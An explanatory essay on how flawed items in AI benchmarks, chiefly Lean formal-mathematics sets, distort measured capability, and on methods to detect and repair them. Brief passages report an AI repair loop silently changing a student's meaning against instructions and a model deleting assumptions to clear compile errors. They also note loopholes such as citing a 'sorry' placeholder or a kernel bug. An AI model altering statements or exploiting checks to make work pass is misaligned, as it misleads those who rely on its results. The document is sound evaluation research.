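# Filtering benchmark problems for validity, and how flawed problems distort measured AI capability

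## What makes a benchmark problem valid, and what a proof checker can certify

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. The system attempts every problem, a marking procedure decides which attempts succeed, and the share of successes is the system's score. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmarks steer investment and engineering effort. But a score means little if its problems are ambiguous, false or wrongly marked.

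Every benchmark problem needs a way to mark responses. GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, has an answer key with one number for each question. On HELM, a public leaderboard, a program called a grader compares that number with the last number in the model's response. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against a set of tests. In formal mathematics, software checks whether the model has proved a formal statement, which is a claim written in a computer language. An item is one problem together with its answer key, tests or formal statement. It is valid if a response passes exactly when it solves the problem the item's makers intended.

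Formal mathematics looks like the safest subject to grade by machine, because the software checks the whole proof and not only a final number. The usual language is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. People use it to write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can verify. Lean's kernel is a small program that, according to the Lean manual, only checks proof terms, which are proofs with every inference spelled out. Users rarely write these terms by hand. Instead, they write commands called tactics, which generate the terms. The kernel then checks the result, so a bug in a tactic does not let a false theorem through. Most work in Lean also uses Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems.

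Here is a short statement from Mathlib:

`theorem Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ (p : ℕ), n ≤ p ∧ Prime p`

In words, the statement is that for every natural number n there exists a natural number p such that n is less than or equal to p and p is prime. This is Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The word "infinite" appears only in the name, which doesn't affect the claim, so a reader has to recognize that finding a prime beyond every bound is equivalent to there being infinitely many. Small edits can change the meaning. Deleting "Prime p" makes the claim trivial, because p can be n itself. Moving the choice of p to the front, so that a single p has to work for every n, makes the claim false, because no natural number is at least as large as all the others. Lean accepts both edited versions as well-formed statements.

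A prover is an AI system that tries to produce a proof the kernel accepts. A formal benchmark gives it a list of statements like this one, with the proofs left blank.

### From source problem to score

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and divided the scoring process into five steps. The first is a source problem in ordinary mathematical language, such as an olympiad question, a textbook exercise or a research conjecture. Second, a person or a model translates the problem into a formal statement. Translation by a model is called autoformalization. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, note that this term usually covers only the statement and not the proof. Third, the prover writes a proof of the formal statement. Fourth, the kernel checks the proof and passes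 or fails it. Fifth, the evaluation software counts the passes and reports a rate.

Only the fourth step in this chain provides mathematical certainty. Ammanamanchi and Bhat's team call that point the trust boundary. The kernel certifies that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. It has no access to the source problem, so it cannot detect that the source was false or that the translator left out a condition. It also does not check how the evaluation software counts.

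The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and claims to settle only the first. Its strictest procedure uses a tool named comparator. Someone writes the statement in a trusted file, a possibly dishonest party submits a proof, and comparator checks that the statement proved exactly matches the trusted one and that several independently written kernels accept the proof. According to the manual, this procedure still assumes, among other things, that the trusted file contains no errors, and in a benchmark that file is the problem itself.

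*Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidance for newcomers, points out that anyone can write down a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and a proof of it may have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of some famous results. For anything else, the guidance calls for a Lean expert to confirm that the formal claim is the intended one.

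A formal statement is faithful if it claims the same thing as its source problem. If it does not, it is a misformalization.

### How items go wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues group faults by where they arise and what would repair them. Fidelity issues arise in translation, and the remedy is careful review when the item is made. Maintenance issues include defects in the source and the slow decay of a benchmark as Lean and Mathlib change. Evaluation loopholes are faults in the checking, and can occur even when the item is perfect. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a kernel bug of this kind, which let a malicious program pass off any statement as proved until that release fixed it.

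Some problems are broken before anyone translates them. ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, contains one about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The source gives the general solution in integers as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. Take n = 1. Then x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, and the equation fails, with 28 on the left and 40 on the right. Whoever wrote the source swapped two letters. The formula should begin u + x√3, which for n = 1 gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides come to 16. A perfect translation of the false version would still be false. (The actual translation also leaves out the definition of u, so the item has two faults.)

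A source problem can be ill posed without stating anything false. In another example from the same audit, the task is to find quadratic polynomials with positive whole-number coefficients that take the value 17 at two different primes. No such polynomial exists, because a quadratic with positive coefficients increases for positive x and so cannot take the same value at two primes.

The most common worry in translating a theorem is that something gets left out, and the effect depends on which part is missing. In a theorem, a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. Leaving out an assumption makes the theorem stronger, because it has to cover more cases, while leaving out part of the conclusion makes it weaker.

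The benchmark ProofNet includes Exercise 3.8 from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook but omits one of its assumptions. Given a linear map T from a vector space V to another space, the exercise asks for a proof that V contains a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) and that T maps onto everything it reaches from V. Axler assumes that V has finite dimension, but the Lean version does not. The Lean version is therefore unfaithful, since it claims more than Axler did, but it is still true and provable. The standard proof takes U to be a complement of the null space, meaning that every vector in V can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a vector in U and a vector in the null space. Complements also exist in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which The Lean Language Reference counts among the standard axioms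 of Lean's logic. Ammanamanchi and colleagues are therefore mistaken in treating the assumption as essential to the result.

A missing assumption made one problem false in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem, from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, takes 997 points in a plane, joins every two with a segment, colours each midpoint red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1991 red points. The first formal version did not require the points to be distinct, and if all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point. A later version added the requirement. The first version also paired each point with itself, which coloured the original points red and would have made the bound easier to reach if the points had been distinct.

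A simpler flaw is leaving out part of a problem's conclusion. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality occurs. Several versions of miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, include only the inequality. A version from the company Harmonic adds that equality holds exactly when all three sides are equal.

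Omitting a condition from the conclusion can also make a problem easier. One textbook exercise is to prove that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The Lean statement allows p to be any number, so it can be proved immediately by choosing p = 1 and the subgroup containing only the identity.

In their audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues group missing assumptions and missing parts together as "specification errors", and describe the result as a valid statement that is weaker than intended and therefore easier to prove. That is right for the triangle and the group of 312 elements. But a missing assumption makes a statement stronger than intended and therefore harder, or impossible, to prove, as their own example of the red points shows. The category is still useful for repairs, since somebody has to add what is missing in each case, but it does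 not predict whether the flawed item is too easy or impossible.

Translators also pick the wrong kind of number. For example, the smallest integer n for which 1/2 < n/9 is 5. A formal version in the audit's examples uses natural-number division, which Lean rounds down, so 1/2 becomes 0 and n/9 stays at 0 until n reaches 9. This makes the statement that 5 is the smallest such number false. The error isn't visible in the formula's text, which looks just like the original.

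Some flawed items are vacuous, meaning that their assumptions contradict each other and so imply any conclusion. An earlier CombiBench item deals with an endless repeating word made of the letters a and b. Its minimal period N, the shortest shift that leaves the word unchanged, is larger than 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that at least n shorter words occur in it in a certain way. To express that N is minimal, the translator wrote that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and it is a period of every word under Lean's definition, since a shift by zero changes nothing. The assumptions therefore imply both that zero is a period and that it is not. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce a model's proof that derives this contradiction in a few lines without using the combinatorics. The proof is valid, so the kernel correctly accepts it. Restricting the condition to numbers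 above zero repairs the item.

Mishandling zero can also make a problem vacuous, even when the problem has nothing to do with minimality. In the benchmark FormalMath, one problem assumes that for every positive integer n, the terms of a sequence indexed by the divisors of n add up to 2ⁿ. In the Lean version, the assumption covers every natural number, including zero. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of zero as empty, so at n = 0 the assumption equates an empty sum, which is 0, with 2⁰, which is 1. The assumption can therefore never hold, which makes the problem vacuous.

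The work of proving a faithful statement can also change over time, even when the mathematical claim stays the same. When ProofNet first appeared, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set (a closed set with no isolated points), so ProofNet supplied its own. A later version uses the definition that Mathlib has since added. The two definitions are mathematically equivalent, but in Lean a prover must prove that equivalence before using facts about one to reason about the other.

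Benchmarks that ask for an answer instead of a proof have no translation step, but they have other flaws. Truong and colleagues distinguish three kinds, and GSM8K contains an example of each. In one question, four girls raise money. Alexandra raises $430, Kim raises $320 more than Alexandra, Sarah raises $300, and Maryam raises $400 more than Sarah. The total is $2,180, but the answer key gives $2,280 because its author added $400 instead of Sarah's $300.

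An ambiguous question has more than one defensible reading, but its answer key allows only one. In one example, Abraham owns 80 square meters of land, sells half for $50, then sells "another 1/4 of his land" for $30, and sells the rest at $3 per square meter. If the quarter refers to the land he has left, he earns $170, which matches the answer key. If it refers to the original plot, he earns $140.

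Grading faults are harder to spot because the question and the answer key are both fine. In one problem, Peter buys popsicles and ice cream bars for a total of seven dollars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that wrote the price the way the question writes prices were marked wrong. Reviewers can find this kind of fault only by reading the models' responses.

### Impossible items and easy ones

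For measurement, a flaw's effect on the solver matters more than its cause. Unprovable items, such as the one about coinciding points or the one about 1/2 < n/9, lower scores because no prover can pass them, however much it improves, as long as the checking is sound. Weakened items, which claim less than their sources, raise scores by giving credit for less work than the original problem demands. Vacuous items also raise scores, by giving credit for noticing that the assumptions contradict each other. The cause of a flaw does not reliably predict its effect. Choosing the wrong numbers made one of the items above unprovable and another vacuous, while the missing assumption in Axler's exercise made it neither.

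This limits what any single safeguard can do. Yousefzadeh and Cao want every formal benchmark to include the source problems, the formal statements, and proofs of each in ordinary language and in Lean. They argue that writing the Lean proofs before release ensures that all the theorems are provable and correct. This can take a lot of work, since the Lean proof of a single olympiad problem in miniF2F runs to about 1,200 lines. A Lean proof does establish that a formal statement is provable, but not that it expresses the intended problem. The item about repeating words has a proof that the kernel accepts, and so would the exercise on groups of order 312 with p = 1. Requiring proofs therefore removes unprovable items, but items that a faulty formal statement has made too easy remain unless someone reads the proof and questions why it is so short.

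A flawed answer key can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. In the carnival problem, a model that adds up the money correctly fails, but one that makes the same mistake as the key's author passes. A model cannot pass a false Lean statement by making a matching mistake. The mark for the problem about Abraham's land depends on which interpretation the model chooses, and the mark for Peter's popsicles depends on whether the answer includes two zeros after the decimal point.

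## Checking the source problem before translating it

A faithful translation of a false source problem is also false, so someone has to correct the source before translating it. In ProverBench's problem about x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, the correction looks simple because the only error in the printed solution, x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ with u = y − 2x, is that x and u are swapped in the first equation.

The printed formula fails for every n. It produces only values of x and u that satisfy x² − 3u² = 1. But substituting y = u + 2x into the equation shows that a solution must satisfy u² − 3x² = 1. Adding these two conditions gives −2(x² + u²) = 2, which is impossible.

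With the letters swapped back, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues propose, the formula produces only solutions, but it still misses some. For example, x = 0 and y = −1 solve the equation, but u + x√3 is then −1, which is not a power of 2 + √3. An editor could allow minus signs and negative powers, or could ask only for a proof that each power gives a solution. Both statements are true, but the second is much easier to prove because it doesn't require showing that no other solutions exist. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that helps researchers check their own papers in Lean. The system keeps the author involved partly because a false statement usually has many possible corrections.

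Source errors are also easy to confuse with mistranslations and missing earlier results. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Lean proofs of a large body of group theory from scattered books and papers. They point out that any of these three problems can explain why nobody can prove a translated statement. Their workflow refers the cases it cannot settle to people.

An automatic translator can even hide the error. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. In 12 cases, a step contained a small mistake, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible sizes. The Lean version would not compile, so the system's repair loop corrected the mistake, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

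Translation still causes more errors than flawed sources do, at least where people choose the problems carefully. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements begun at Google DeepMind, have fixed 291 misformalizations. Two kinds of translation error account for 83% of them, so at most 17% came from sources that were wrong or lacked detail. These figures cover only the errors that someone noticed.

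### Recovering what the textbook leaves out

A correct textbook exercise can become incomplete when someone copies it out, because authors often state an assumption once and rely on it for the rest of a chapter. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that AI agents often miss such assumptions, and that the fault emerges only in later proof attempts. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that even theorems in a leading journal sometimes lack a hypothesis.

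Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAM-Bench*, designed a pipeline for exercises that rely on material elsewhere in the textbook. Their benchmark has 1,000 Lean statements from 778 textbook exercises in optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis. One exercise they processed is to prove that the coefficient matrix in equation (14.16) is invertible exactly when a matrix A has full row rank, meaning that no row of A is a linear combination of the others. This exercise can't be translated into Lean without equation (14.16).

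The pipeline first extracts exercises from online textbooks. A language model removes hints, background stories and plotting instructions but keeps the formulas and cross-references. The pipeline then looks up each cross-reference in the book and follows any further references in the passages it finds, up to a fixed depth. For instance, one exercise refers to an algorithm that relies on a numbered formula. The model merges the retrieved passages into the exercise, makes the notation consistent, and rewrites the result as a standalone theorem.

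At this point the model also writes out conditions that the book leaves unstated, such as a denominator being nonzero. It may add a condition only if the exercise or the recovered text supports it, or if part of the existing statement would make no sense without it. The pipeline saves the text after each step, so anyone can trace where an error entered.

A model then compares the standalone theorem with the original exercise and assigns one of three labels:

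- **Accept** means that the model found no fault.
- **Revise** means that the theorem has a local fault, which may be a missing assumption, a missing definition or a change in the task.
- **Hold** means that the theorem still depends on text the pipeline did not recover, that its form does not suit Lean, or that the review itself failed.

The exercise about equation (14.16) received a "revise" label. Its standalone version concerned a block matrix with rows (0, Aᵀ, I), (A, 0, 0) and (S, 0, X), where X and S are diagonal. It omitted the book's assumption that the diagonal entries of X and S are positive. If X and S are both zero, the block matrix is not invertible, whatever A is.

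The repaired version requires positive entries, which makes the theorem true. The reviewing model had wrongly described this condition as equivalent to X and S being invertible, and a repair that used that wording would have left the item false. For example, if A = (1 1), S is the identity, and X has diagonal entries 1 and −1, then A has full row rank and X and S are invertible, but the large matrix is not.

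### What the review accepted

Long and colleagues put 1,550 candidates through the first review. They set aside 351 that were on hold because of missing text. A model repaired the other 578 on hold and the 211 marked "revise", and all of these went through a second review.

| Candidates | Number | Accept | Revise | Hold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First review | 1,550 | 410 (26.5%) | 211 (13.6%) | 929 (59.9%) |
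| Marked "revise", after repair | 211 | 93 (44.1%) | 67 (31.8%) | 51 (24.2%) |
| Marked "hold", after repair | 578 | 338 (58.5%) | 94 (16.3%) | 146 (25.3%) |

Repair added 431 exercises, bringing the total to 841, or 54.3% of the candidates. More than three-quarters of the additions came from the "hold" group. Many of these only had to be restated as theorems, since 512 of the 929 held candidates were tasks such as "compute" or "describe". The 211 candidates marked "revise" had faults in their content, and fewer than half passed after repair. In 118 of the 211, the standalone theorem no longer set the same task as the exercise, so the pipeline's own rewriting had caused many of the faults the review found.

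After translation into Lean, a further review compared each formal declaration with its standalone theorem and rated 92.5% of declarations usable. This higher figure covers only candidates that had passed the source review. Long and colleagues excluded the unusable declarations unless a corrected version passed a new review. The finished benchmark has 778 exercises, about half of the original 1,550.

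A language model made the judgments behind all of these percentages, and Long and colleagues treat them as diagnostic signals, not as the only test of correctness. The 54.3% is therefore the share that a model approved, which may differ from the share that is sound.

The source review also uses the printed exercise as its standard, which makes errors in the book hard to find. One exercise divides each side of a square into q intervals and numbers the (q + 1)² grid points row by row. For q = 2, each row has three points, so the first small square has corners 1, 2, 4 and 5. But the exercise's formula for that square uses the difference between points 2 and 3, and point 3 is not a corner. The standalone theorem numbered the corners to match this formula. The reviewing model flagged the wrong numbering but classified it as a departure from the source, although the source contains the same error.

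Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how well two models from 2025 could detect errors in problem statements. They measured this with F1, which reaches 1 only if a model finds every error and raises no false alarms. The models scored 0.29 and 0.10 on this task, compared with 0.51 and 0.48 at detecting conditions missing from the formal version. Stronger models have appeared since, but a reviewer that is good at comparing a problem statement with its formal version may still be weak at finding errors that appear in both.

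### Completing a theorem without giving away the proof

Theorems in research papers need similar repairs. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 398 problems from 138 papers accepted at STOC and COLT, conferences on theoretical computer science and learning theory. The solver has to write a proof in ordinary language. A model selects one to four main theorems from each paper, and a fixed sequence of steps completes them by inserting the paper's definitions, replacing references to numbered equations with the equations themselves, and adding standard background, labeled as an addition.

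One step restores the order of events in the problem statement. In a forecasting problem, the learner sees other people's forecasts, makes its own prediction, and only then sees the outcome. If the statement omitted this order, a solver could propose an algorithm that waits for the outcome and copies it.

The final steps delete the paper's intermediate results, which would supply parts of the proof. If the task includes designing an algorithm, they also delete the algorithm and change a claim about "Algorithm 1" into a claim that some algorithm exists with the same guarantee under the same assumptions.

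A theorem on forecasting shows how much a named algorithm can reveal. An outside forecaster makes predictions over T rounds, using |Q| distinct forecasts. The forecaster's improved loss is the loss it would have had if each distinct forecast had been replaced by the best fixed prediction for the rounds in which it appeared. The theorem assumes a prediction algorithm whose loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed prediction by at most α(T), where α is concave. It claims that some learning algorithm's loss exceeds the improved loss by at most |Q| α(T/|Q|).

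One working construction runs a separate copy of the given algorithm for each distinct forecast. A copy that runs for n rounds loses at most α(n) more than the best fixed prediction for those rounds. Because α is concave, the sum of these bounds is largest when the rounds are split evenly among the copies, so the total is at most |Q| α(T/|Q|). A solver who already knows the construction only has to do this short calculation.

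Hiding an algorithm can also create a shortcut. Some theorems assume a procedure with guaranteed performance, and a solver might apply it to artificial inputs for which the guarantee would not hold. Yang and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to check for this shortcut and, where necessary, add a clause limiting the procedure to its intended inputs. The clause blocks the shortcut, but it adds a condition that is not in the source paper and could exclude a different, legitimate proof.

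Yang and colleagues reviewed 61 of the 398 statements by hand, including 21 they had used to develop the rules. They judged all the other 40 faithful and self-contained. Even if those 40 were a random sample, a fault rate of up to about 7% would be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

### Repairing or discarding

The alternative to repairing doubtful problems is to drop them all. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes this policy for a set of mathematical training problems. A model checked 5,440 candidates, and the researchers excluded any that it could not confirm as well posed and correctly answered. After they also removed duplicates, 3,322 remained.

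Discarding problems can change what a benchmark measures, even though it doesn't alter the meaning of the problems that remain. Without repair, CAM-Bench would have had 410 exercises ready for translation instead of 841. It would have lost exercises that rely on definitions or assumptions from elsewhere in the book, and working with such context is one of the abilities the benchmark is meant to test.

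Repairing these exercises keeps more of them but risks adding assumptions their authors never made. Under CAM-Bench's rules, a repair may clean up notation, insert text that the pipeline has already recovered, restore an assumption that the source supports, or turn a question into a theorem. It may not add unsupported assumptions, invent missing material, weaken or strengthen the claim, or change what the solver has to prove. The model may edit only the final version, and every repaired theorem goes back for review. Long and colleagues discard an exercise if they cannot recover its missing text from a verified source.

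These limits are hard to keep to when an exercise is not already a theorem. One exercise is to explain how an optimization method can halve its storage if a matrix B₀ stays fixed. In the repaired version, a vector q is defined as y − B₀s, and the task is to prove that rᵀy equals rᵀq + rᵀB₀s for another stored vector r. This follows immediately from the definition of q. Long and colleagues present the repair as representative, but it removes most of the original task, which was to work out why the storage can be halved.

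Other added conditions are necessary, as in Erdős Problem 978 in *Formal Conjectures*, which concerns a polynomial f of degree k with whole-number coefficients. The original question was whether infinitely many values of f are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. Attempts to formalize the question showed that it needed more conditions. The new version requires that k be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divide every value of f.

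Two of these conditions exclude trivial cases. When k = 3, only 1 and −1 qualify, and a cubic polynomial takes those values only finitely often. If the (k − 2)th power of one prime divides every value, no value qualifies. The extra conditions went into both the informal question and the Lean statement, so the two still match.

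## Compiling the formal statement and testing it by machine

After translation, the first check is whether Lean can compile the formal statement. The benchmark's makers usually have no proof yet, so they write `sorry` where the proof would go. Lean works out the type of every expression, meaning the kind of object it stands for, such as a natural number or a 3-by-2 matrix, and reports an error if the types do not fit together. Compiling catches unbalanced brackets, references to definitions that Mathlib does not have, and products of matrices whose sizes do not match.

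Compilation does not test whether the statement is true. The statement 2 + 2 = 5 compiles because it is a well-formed equation between numbers. Neither the compiler nor the kernel receives the source problem as input.

When a statement fails to compile, most pipelines ask a model to repair it. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this while generating small lemmas that Mathlib lacks. The model receives its own code and the compiler's error messages, and is told to fix the errors without attempting a proof. This repeats until the errors are gone or the attempts run out. The paper acknowledges that a repaired statement is only known to be well formed and may no longer mean what it did before. For example, if an assumption contains a misspelled name, the model can remove the error by deleting the assumption instead of correcting the spelling.

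Some statements compile but have no content. *FVSpec* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns tests of Python programs into Lean theorems. One kind of useless output was a theorem that a function returns `()`, which is true whatever the function does because `()` is the only value of its type.

Lean lets later proofs cite a theorem whose proof is the placeholder `sorry`, so if `sorry` stays in the released file, a prover could "prove" an item by citing the item itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead recommend the command `proof_wanted`, which checks that a statement is well formed but does not make it available to later proofs.

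### Variables that Lean adds by itself

By default, compiling a Lean statement often doesn't catch a mistyped variable name. According to Lean's reference manual, an undeclared name in a statement becomes a new variable whenever Lean can infer its type, which saves people from writing routine declarations. On Lean Zulip (2024), the Lean community's chat forum, Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen gave the example `x = Real.pi`, which compiles even if x is undeclared. Lean infers that x is a real number, and the statement then claims that every real number equals π.

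Suppose a translator wants to state that if x = π then sin x = 0, but types y in the assumption:

`theorem sine_at_pi (x : ℝ) (h : y = Real.pi) : Real.sin x = 0`

If a typo changes the assumption x = π to y = π, Lean adds y as a second real number, and the compiler reports no error. The statement is now that for all real x and y, if y = π then sin x = 0. The assumption no longer restricts x, so the conclusion would have to hold for every x. It fails at x = 1, so the typo has made an easy item unprovable.

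In the manual's example, a program misspells `Answer` as `Asnwer`. Lean creates a type called `Asnwer`, and a confusing error appears later, where the program tries to use it. A benchmark statement that ends in `sorry` may have no later line to reveal the typo. A participant in *Documenting lean pitfalls*, a discussion started by Voss (2025), pointed out that Lean's editor can display the variables Lean has added. However, nobody is watching an editor when a pipeline compiles thousands of statements.

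Two settings control this behavior. Turning off `relaxedAutoImplicit` limits the added variables to names with a single character followed by any number of digits, which catches `Asnwer` but not `y`. Turning off `autoImplicit` catches both, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend it for every benchmark. Mathlib turns it off for its own files, but a benchmark that imports Mathlib has to turn it off separately. Neither setting helps if the translator mistakenly types another variable that the statement declares.

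### Arithmetic that always returns a value

Lean's arithmetic creates a subtler problem, because a function in Lean has to return a value for every input of its type. Natural numbers can't be negative, so subtracting them stops at zero. Lean's *Natural numbers* gives the example 5 − 10 = 0, and the same calculation with integers gives −5. The statement "(n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural n" is therefore false in Lean, because at n = 0 the left side is 0 + 1 = 1.

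In Lean, division by zero gives zero. The entry for natural-number division on LeanSearch, a search engine for Mathlib, includes the example 5 / 0 = 0, and Mathlib uses the same convention for real numbers. The claim that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 is false in ordinary mathematics, but it can be proved in Lean by taking x = 0.

Lean users call these "junk values". In Voss's discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained that which value is chosen matters less than having one. Mathlib's theorems about division require a nonzero divisor wherever they need one, so the convention does not make Lean's mathematics inconsistent. But a translator who copies a formula and leaves out the condition gets no warning. Junk values are also hard to guess. Mathlib gives the square root of a negative number as 0, but its logarithm ignores the sign, so log(−2) equals log 2. Ammanamanchi and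 colleagues incorrectly list the logarithm of every negative number as 0.

A junk value greatly changes one problem in FormalMATH. The source problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The answer is that M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b is 0 whenever b is 4 or less.

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
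|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} in both versions. In ordinary arithmetic, N is M with 1 added. In Lean, N contains neither 1 nor 2, which makes it a proper subset of M. The formal statement therefore has the inclusion the wrong way round.

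Another problem in the same audit gives P = t² − 12t + 180 and asks on which day t, from 1 to 6, P is 160. The answer is day 2. But the formal statement uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0, so t² − 12t is 0 on all six days and P is always 180. The statement says that P = 160 if and only if t = 2, which can't be proved because it fails at t = 2, the correct answer. If the translator had written only "if P = 160 then t = 2", the same subtraction error would have made the statement true but trivial, because P is never 160.

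A reviewer who reads these formulas as ordinary mathematics will approve them. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) includes a prompt designed to prevent this. The prompt lists junk values and instructs the reviewing model to mark a statement incorrect if it holds in standard mathematics but fails in Lean because of one of them.

### Searching for counterexamples and contradictions

The simplest test of a statement that compiles is to look for values that satisfy its assumptions but not its conclusion. The checker built by Ammanamanchi and colleagues tries values in small ranges, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and uses Lean tactics that settle a claim by computation. Plausible, a Lean library that generates test cases, is another option. *SeQLean* (2026) adapts it to check whether two database queries always return the same result. The tool generates databases and runs both queries on each. If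 the results differ, it shrinks the database to a minimal counterexample and reports it. Each reported counterexample comes with a Lean proof that the claim fails, so there are no false alarms.

These searches need claims that a computer can evaluate case by case, which rules out many statements about real numbers or infinite sets. For those, a model can suggest a counterexample and Lean can check it. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a language model trained to propose counterexamples, paired with a prover that writes a formal proof for each one. Some of the problems it uses are known theorems with an assumption removed, and a missing assumption is also a common translation error.

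A counterexample can show that a statement is false when rereading it does not. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that an AI agent missed in several rounds of review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve without requiring the curve to be steadily rising or falling. For example, if a curve starts and ends at zero but rises in between, a rectangle as high as either end has no area, but the region under the curve does. The agent kept leaving the proofs unfinished and proposing larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The developers now recommend rechecking the statement whenever a proof stays unfinished for long.

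A counterexample has to satisfy the item's assumptions, so the search finds nothing when no values satisfy them. Detecting these vacuous items takes a separate test, which tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use the standard tactics `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic on whole numbers, and `simp`, which simplifies expressions. These are enough to catch an item that assumes both x < 0 and x > 0.

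Other contradictions are harder to find by machine. One source problem has increasing numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and defines aₙ₊₁ as a₁ to make the pattern circular. The translator made a list of n + 1 numbers and assumed both that the whole list increases and that its last entry equals its first. These assumptions contradict each other for every n ≥ 1, but both hold when n = 0 because the list then has only one entry. Unless something else in the statement excludes n = 0, the assumptions are consistent, and the test passes an item that is vacuously true in every case of interest.

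### Trying to prove the opposite

A more general test is to give a prover the negation of the statement. If it proves the negation, the original statement is false and the item is unprovable. *FaithformBench* (2026) runs a prover on both the statement and its negation, with two attempts at each, and records the result as proved, refuted or inconclusive.

The negation has to cover the whole statement. If the statement is that every positive n has some property, its negation is that at least one positive n lacks it. A program that negates only the conclusion produces the much stronger claim that every positive n lacks the property. Testing that claim can miss a false statement, because most values of n may still have the property. It can also report a true statement as false, because the assumptions of a vacuous item imply the opposite of its conclusion as easily as the conclusion itself. The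 instructions for the prover in *h1* (2026) avoid both errors by requiring every variable and assumption to go inside the negation.

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, used this test when they built their benchmark, and it removed 1.6% of all their statements. One of these was the claim that the integers greater than 1 with a certain property are exactly 6, 9 and 15. Its negation is that the two sets differ. The machine-written proof goes as follows:

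1. Assume that the two sets are equal, so that every integer belongs to both or to neither.
2. Consider 7. It is not 6, 9 or 15, so it must lack the property.
3. If 7 lacks the property, there must be two whole numbers, k and l, that violate the property's definition. The definition limits both to a finite range.
4. Go through every possible k and l. Lean confirms that no pair violates the definition.
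5. So 7 does have the property, which contradicts step 2.

One misplaced number makes a claim about a complete list of solutions false. Proving the claim false does not establish whether the mistake was in the source or in the translation, or what the correct list is.

A failed attempt at disproof is much less informative than a successful one. Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, among other provers, for disproof. A version of it proved only 10.18% of the finished benchmark with 32 attempts per problem. Its success rate on disproofs could be higher, since a disproof may need only one well-chosen number. But a prover that fails on about nine problems in ten could easily fail to disprove a false statement too.

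Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are false, and the prover refutes one in five of the false ones. The test removes 10 statements and leaves 40 false ones among 990, so the share of false statements falls only from 5% to about 4%.

*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a project in which an AI agent tries to show that each proposed statement is false, vacuous or wrong in scope. The paper warns that failing to find a counterexample is not evidence of truth. It is some evidence, but its strength depends on how often the search succeeds when a statement is false. The opposite mistake is to treat a failed proof as a sign that the statement is false. *h1* calls this a fallacy and allows its prover to switch to a disproof only when it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation.

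Better provers make the test more useful. Liu and colleagues note that the best reported success rate on miniF2F rose from 50% to 96% between 2024 and 2025, so repeating the test on an older benchmark should settle many items for which it was once inconclusive. Researchers can also find disproofs while evaluating a prover. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports one for an item about four primes below 100. The item came from a dataset in which models had translated 19.7% of the problems. The prover found a contradiction, changed the statement to its negation and proved that.

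Trying to prove a statement's negation usually misses vacuous or weakened items, however strong the prover, because their formal statements are usually true. Some of these statements are very easy to prove, so the last test runs a standard tactic on the original statement and flags it if the tactic succeeds at once. Liu and colleagues use `aesop`, a general proof-search tactic, and exclude the 289 statements it solves. They describe this as a rough proxy for triviality and redundancy.

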